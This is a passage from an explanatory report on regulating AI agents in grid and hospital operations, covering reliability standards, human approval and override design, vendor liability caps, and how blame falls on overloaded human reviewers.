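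The power grid has stricter rules. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, and a law passed in 2005 made them enforceable. One standard requires that certified people fill the control-room jobs that keep the grid reliable. Another requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. These standards would still apply if a company added an AI agent, though they don't specify how confident the agent must be before it acts. NERC's paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is guidance and adds no duties.

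The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The document advises companies to keep people involved in important decisions and to plan for the AI's failure. This advice is not binding, but a court could consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

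States can go further. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an organisation to have a reasonable risk-management policy if a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. This requirement is much weaker than the AI Act's, and it lets the organisation decide when the agent must ask a person.

### Are safeguards too slow, or approvals?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision as AI replaces staff. They want safeguards now, because adding them will be harder and more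 expensive once companies depend on AI.

They also point out that AI needs electricity, water and communications, while the companies that supply them increasingly use AI. If a grid company's agent runs in a data centre powered by the same grid, a blackout could disable the agent when operators most need it. The fallback therefore has to work without the data centre. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the infrastructure that AI depends on.

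The comparison with the internet is a good reason to act early. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, but the European control-room tools described earlier mostly advise operators or are still in trials. The warning is therefore stronger as a prediction than as a description of every control room today.

However, requiring a person's approval can also lead to deaths. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, used probability theory to argue that a machine should sometimes take over without permission. If approval is always required and the person doesn't respond in time, nothing is done. The Kerr County flood alert shows how this can happen, since it waited for a supervisor, although no AI model was reported to be involved.

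This is a strong argument against requiring approval in emergencies that leave no time for an answer, but it doesn't justify removing other safeguards. An organisation can let an agent act without approval and still test it beforehand, limit what it can do, and give people a way to stop it. Article 14 is flexible enough to allow this, so speed and oversight conflict less than either side's examples suggest.

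### Who pays for a mistake

An organisation can comply with all these rules and still suffer a loss. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns on Mondaq that standard contracts for AI software often limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, which may be just a year's subscription. Many also exclude consequential damages, the knock-on losses from a mistake. The firm advises manufacturers on such contracts, so it has an interest in the warning, and it gives no figures for how common these terms are.

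Suppose the hospital group pays $40,000 a year for its agent, and a wrong transfer costs $100,000 in postponed operations and emergency purchases. Even if the vendor is entirely at fault, it owes at most $40,000, and the group bears the other $60,000. If the contract excludes knock-on losses, the group may recover much less. If the cap applies to all claims in a year combined, the group could recover nothing for a second mistake that year.

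A higher cap would probably cost more. If the group expects one such mistake every 20 years, the uncovered $60,000 costs it an average of $3,000 a year, so a cap of $100,000 is worth about that much extra each year, or somewhat more if the group would struggle to absorb a sudden loss. A vendor that bears little of the loss because of the cap and advertises how rarely its agent asks a person has a reason to set the escalation threshold too low, so the group should set it.

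Proving fault may be difficult. In one of the firm's scenarios, an agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in a shipment and pays for air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. The vendor may blame the data, the data supplier may blame the way the group's IT staff set up the agent, and everyone may blame the group for not checking. The firm recommends that the contract specify who must validate the data, who pays if the override doesn't work, and who must keep decision logs and help with an investigation.

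A contract between the hospital group and its vendor doesn't remove an injured patient's rights, and the patient may still have a claim against the hospital. For products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026, new liability rules also let injured people claim compensation from the makers of defective software, and a contract can't remove that right. These rules don't cover the hospital group's own financial losses.

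People harmed by a missing public warning may find it harder to get compensation. US law protects phone companies that meet their duties under the alert system from claims over alerts they carried or failed to carry. It also protects the federal government from many claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court ruled that the government was not liable for the deaths of fishermen who drowned in a storm that its forecasters failed to predict while a weather buoy was faulty. It is unclear how courts would treat a county whose AI agent decided not to send a flood warning, since the county might have made a policy choice when it adopted the agent but none on the night of the flood.

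### When the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. She says the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, both of which involved conventional automation.

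The same thing could happen to the hospital group's supply manager. In the table, she has three hours to answer a request about a transfer, and her deputy then has two. If 40 transfers arrive together and each takes 15 minutes to check, she can check 12 and her deputy eight. If she approves all 40 within her three hours, she has spent at most four and a half minutes on each, on average. Her name will be in the log beside every approval, including the wrong ones, even though the group gave her more work than she could do.

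An approval log alone therefore can't show whether she had a real chance to catch the mistake. The group would also need to record when her phone displayed the question, how many others were waiting, and what she saw. It should keep evidence that she could have refused, such as what happened when she last rejected a transfer, and note whether she could check the stock without the agent's figures. The AI Act's logging rules mainly cover the system, so a company could comply with them and still know little about the reviewer's workload.

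Being able to repeat the agent's work also helps. The grid tools that Picault and Goubet describe can export a study as a program that someone else can run. An investigator could use such a program to check whether the error was visible in the results or hidden in an earlier step.

Elish's objection doesn't excuse every reviewer. The manager bears some responsibility if she had only one question to answer, three hours to answer it and a screen showing that a hospital was about to run out, but approved the transfer without opening the details. The records that protect an overloaded reviewer would also show these facts.

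Hindsight makes errors look more obvious than they were. The group can correct for this by giving the same question, with the same information and time limit, to several other managers who don't know what happened. If most of them also approve the transfer, disciplining one manager will not prevent the next mistake. The directors who approved the table would then have to explain why they relied on a check that competent managers usually get wrong.
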